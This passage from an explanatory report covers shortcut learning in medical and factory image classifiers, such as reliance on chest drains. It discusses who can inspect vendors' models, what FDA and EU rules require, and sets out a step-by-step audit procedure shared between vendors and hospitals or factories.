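Some evidence suggests that the drain problem is widespread. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compares eight foundation models, six of which had trained on medical images that included chest X-rays. For pneumothorax, the study used 4,758 X-rays, half with the disease, and recorded whether each patient had a chest drain and how large the pneumothorax was. Muthyala and colleagues report that the models relied on chest drains for classification, which did not help them outline the air itself. This evidence, too, comes from comparing subgroups, not from erasing the drains from the images.

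If three vendors build on the same foundation model, their products may make the same mistake on the same patient, so a hospital should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation. One audit of the foundation model also cannot clear all three products. The model may encode drains, but each vendor's own training determines how strongly its product's answer depends on them.

Foundation models can also pass on representations that lack useful information. Muthyala and colleagues added tiny marks and areas of blur to X-rays and tested whether linear probes could detect them in the activations of five vision transformers. The probes did little better than guessing (AUC 0.500 to 0.524) on the single summary that each model produces for the whole image, but were almost perfect on the activations of only the patches that covered the alteration. With real lesions, the AUC was up to 0.243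 lower for small ones than for large ones of the same type. This flaw differs from a shortcut because nothing irrelevant replaces the lesion. A classifier that receives only the summary would also have trouble using an equally small artifact. Giving the classifier the patch activations might help, whereas erasing artifacts would not.

### Who can inspect what

Vendors hold the weights and usually the training images, so they can run every test the field has developed. Hospitals and factories usually see only the outputs, and sometimes only some of those. AI-Rad Companion, for example, hides its low scores. CXR-AID detects pneumothorax, lung nodules and areas of dense lung tissue. Nakamura and colleagues note that its heatmap does not specify which of the three it has found, so if a pasted tube made the heatmap highlight an area, the hospital could not be sure that the software had detected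 a pneumothorax. Moleanalyzer-pro is easier to test because it returns a score between 0 and 1, so a matched test can measure changes that don't cross the threshold.

Hospitals that build their own classifiers have full access to them. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA. Gottlieb wants the US Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

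When one company takes over legal responsibility for another's system and the system counts as high-risk, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, generally requires the original company to disclose known failure modes and provide "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". European law also requires a company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system to agree in writing what access it will give, with an exception for some openly licensed components. These duties could help a vendor audit a foundation model it has bought, but they don't entitle a hospital that only uses the finished product to the model's weights or activations.

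### What regulators ask for

As of late 2026, neither the FDA nor the EU appears to require internal inspection. Both ask for forms of bias testing, documentation and monitoring that a vendor can largely do using only the model's inputs and outputs.

In the United States, the most relevant document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which recommends what vendors should submit for approval. It is a draft labelled "Not for implementation", and even the final version will not be binding. Taylor reported in October 2026 that finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

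The draft has chapters on validation and on monitoring performance after release, and an example of a model card, a short public summary of a model. None of its chapter or appendix titles mentions examining a network's components, although a vendor could include this in its description of the model. The introduction discusses bias mainly as a question of whether a device benefits groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age similarly, but a drain shortcut could harm untreated patients equally in all of these groups. In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

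The EU's AI Act will be binding, but its main requirements for medical devices do not apply yet. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives 2 August 2028 as the new starting date for high-risk AI built into products. The law firm Cooley lists medical devices among these products and gives the earlier date as 2 August 2027.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for, prevent and correct biases likely to affect people's health and safety. That wording seems broad enough to include a drain shortcut. The European Union also allows providers to use sensitive personal data for this purpose if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. This could make it easier to compare patients by ethnicity, for example. The exception also covers hospitals that use high-risk systems, but does not require them to test. Providers must also monitor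 their systems after release, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan.

Some of this may change for medical devices. The Commission can limit parts of the AI Act where medical-device law already gives equal protection, and must specify such cases by 2 August 2027. It has also proposed revising the medical-device rules, and said in a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026) that the changes to the AI Act do not affect that proposal.

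### Rules for factory inspection

Most systems that look for scratches or misprints will fall outside the European Union's high-risk rules. Under the 2026 amendments, AI that a company uses solely for quality control unrelated to safety is not a "safety component". The exemption does not apply if a failure would endanger health or safety. A system that checks the printing on a bottle is clearly exempt. One that looks for cracks in brake parts is a harder case, because a missed crack could injure someone. Even without the exemption, the high-risk label depends on further conditions, such as whether the product needs an outside safety assessment.

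The EU has moved its detailed requirements for AI that protects people around machines out of the AI Act and into its machinery law. EUROGIP (2026), a French workplace-safety organisation, gives the example of a vision system that detects humans. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that match the AI Act's high-risk ones, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. A shortcut in a person detector, such as reliance on high-visibility vests, would therefore concern safety regulators, while one in a scratch detector would mostly be for the manufacturer and its customers to settle under their contract.

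### A practical sequence

An audit that combines both kinds of evidence could split the work between the vendor, which has the weights, and the hospital or factory, which has the images.

1. The vendor and the user record the software version, the threshold and every preprocessing step, then run the same original files on both sides. If the scores differ, the systems differ. The resizing experiment is good evidence that this check is worth making.

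2. The user collects recent images from each scanner or production line and labels the visible artifacts. It then compares results with and without each artifact, separately for images with and without the disease or defect. This kind of comparison exposed the drain problem, but it cannot establish the cause.

3. The vendor searches the network for further candidates, using concept directions, sparse features or groups of heatmaps. There is good evidence that such searches can find known and planted shortcuts, and less evidence that they find unexpected ones.

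4. The user, or an outside auditor, adds or removes each suspected artifact in the original files and runs both versions through the actual product, with sham edits as a control. This step has the strongest evidence, because the ink and scale-bar experiments used it on commercial products.

5. If the output depends on an artifact, the vendor repairs the network, then both sides repeat the search and the edits, including edits of artifacts that caused no problem before. Several experiments show that repairs can reduce reliance on a shortcut. There is no established rule for deciding when a repair is complete.

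6. The user keeps the edited pairs and runs them again after every software update or change of equipment. It also continues to compare real results with and without the main artifacts. This follows from the earlier evidence, but none of the field studies described here tested whether such monitoring catches a new shortcut.

The stored pairs can reveal a changed response within a day, but real results accumulate slowly. In Niehoff and colleagues' study, 2% of the patients had a pneumothorax. If half of them already had a drain, a hospital would need about 5,000 X-rays to collect 50 pneumothorax cases without a drain. A detection rate of 70% in those 50 cases would still have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.
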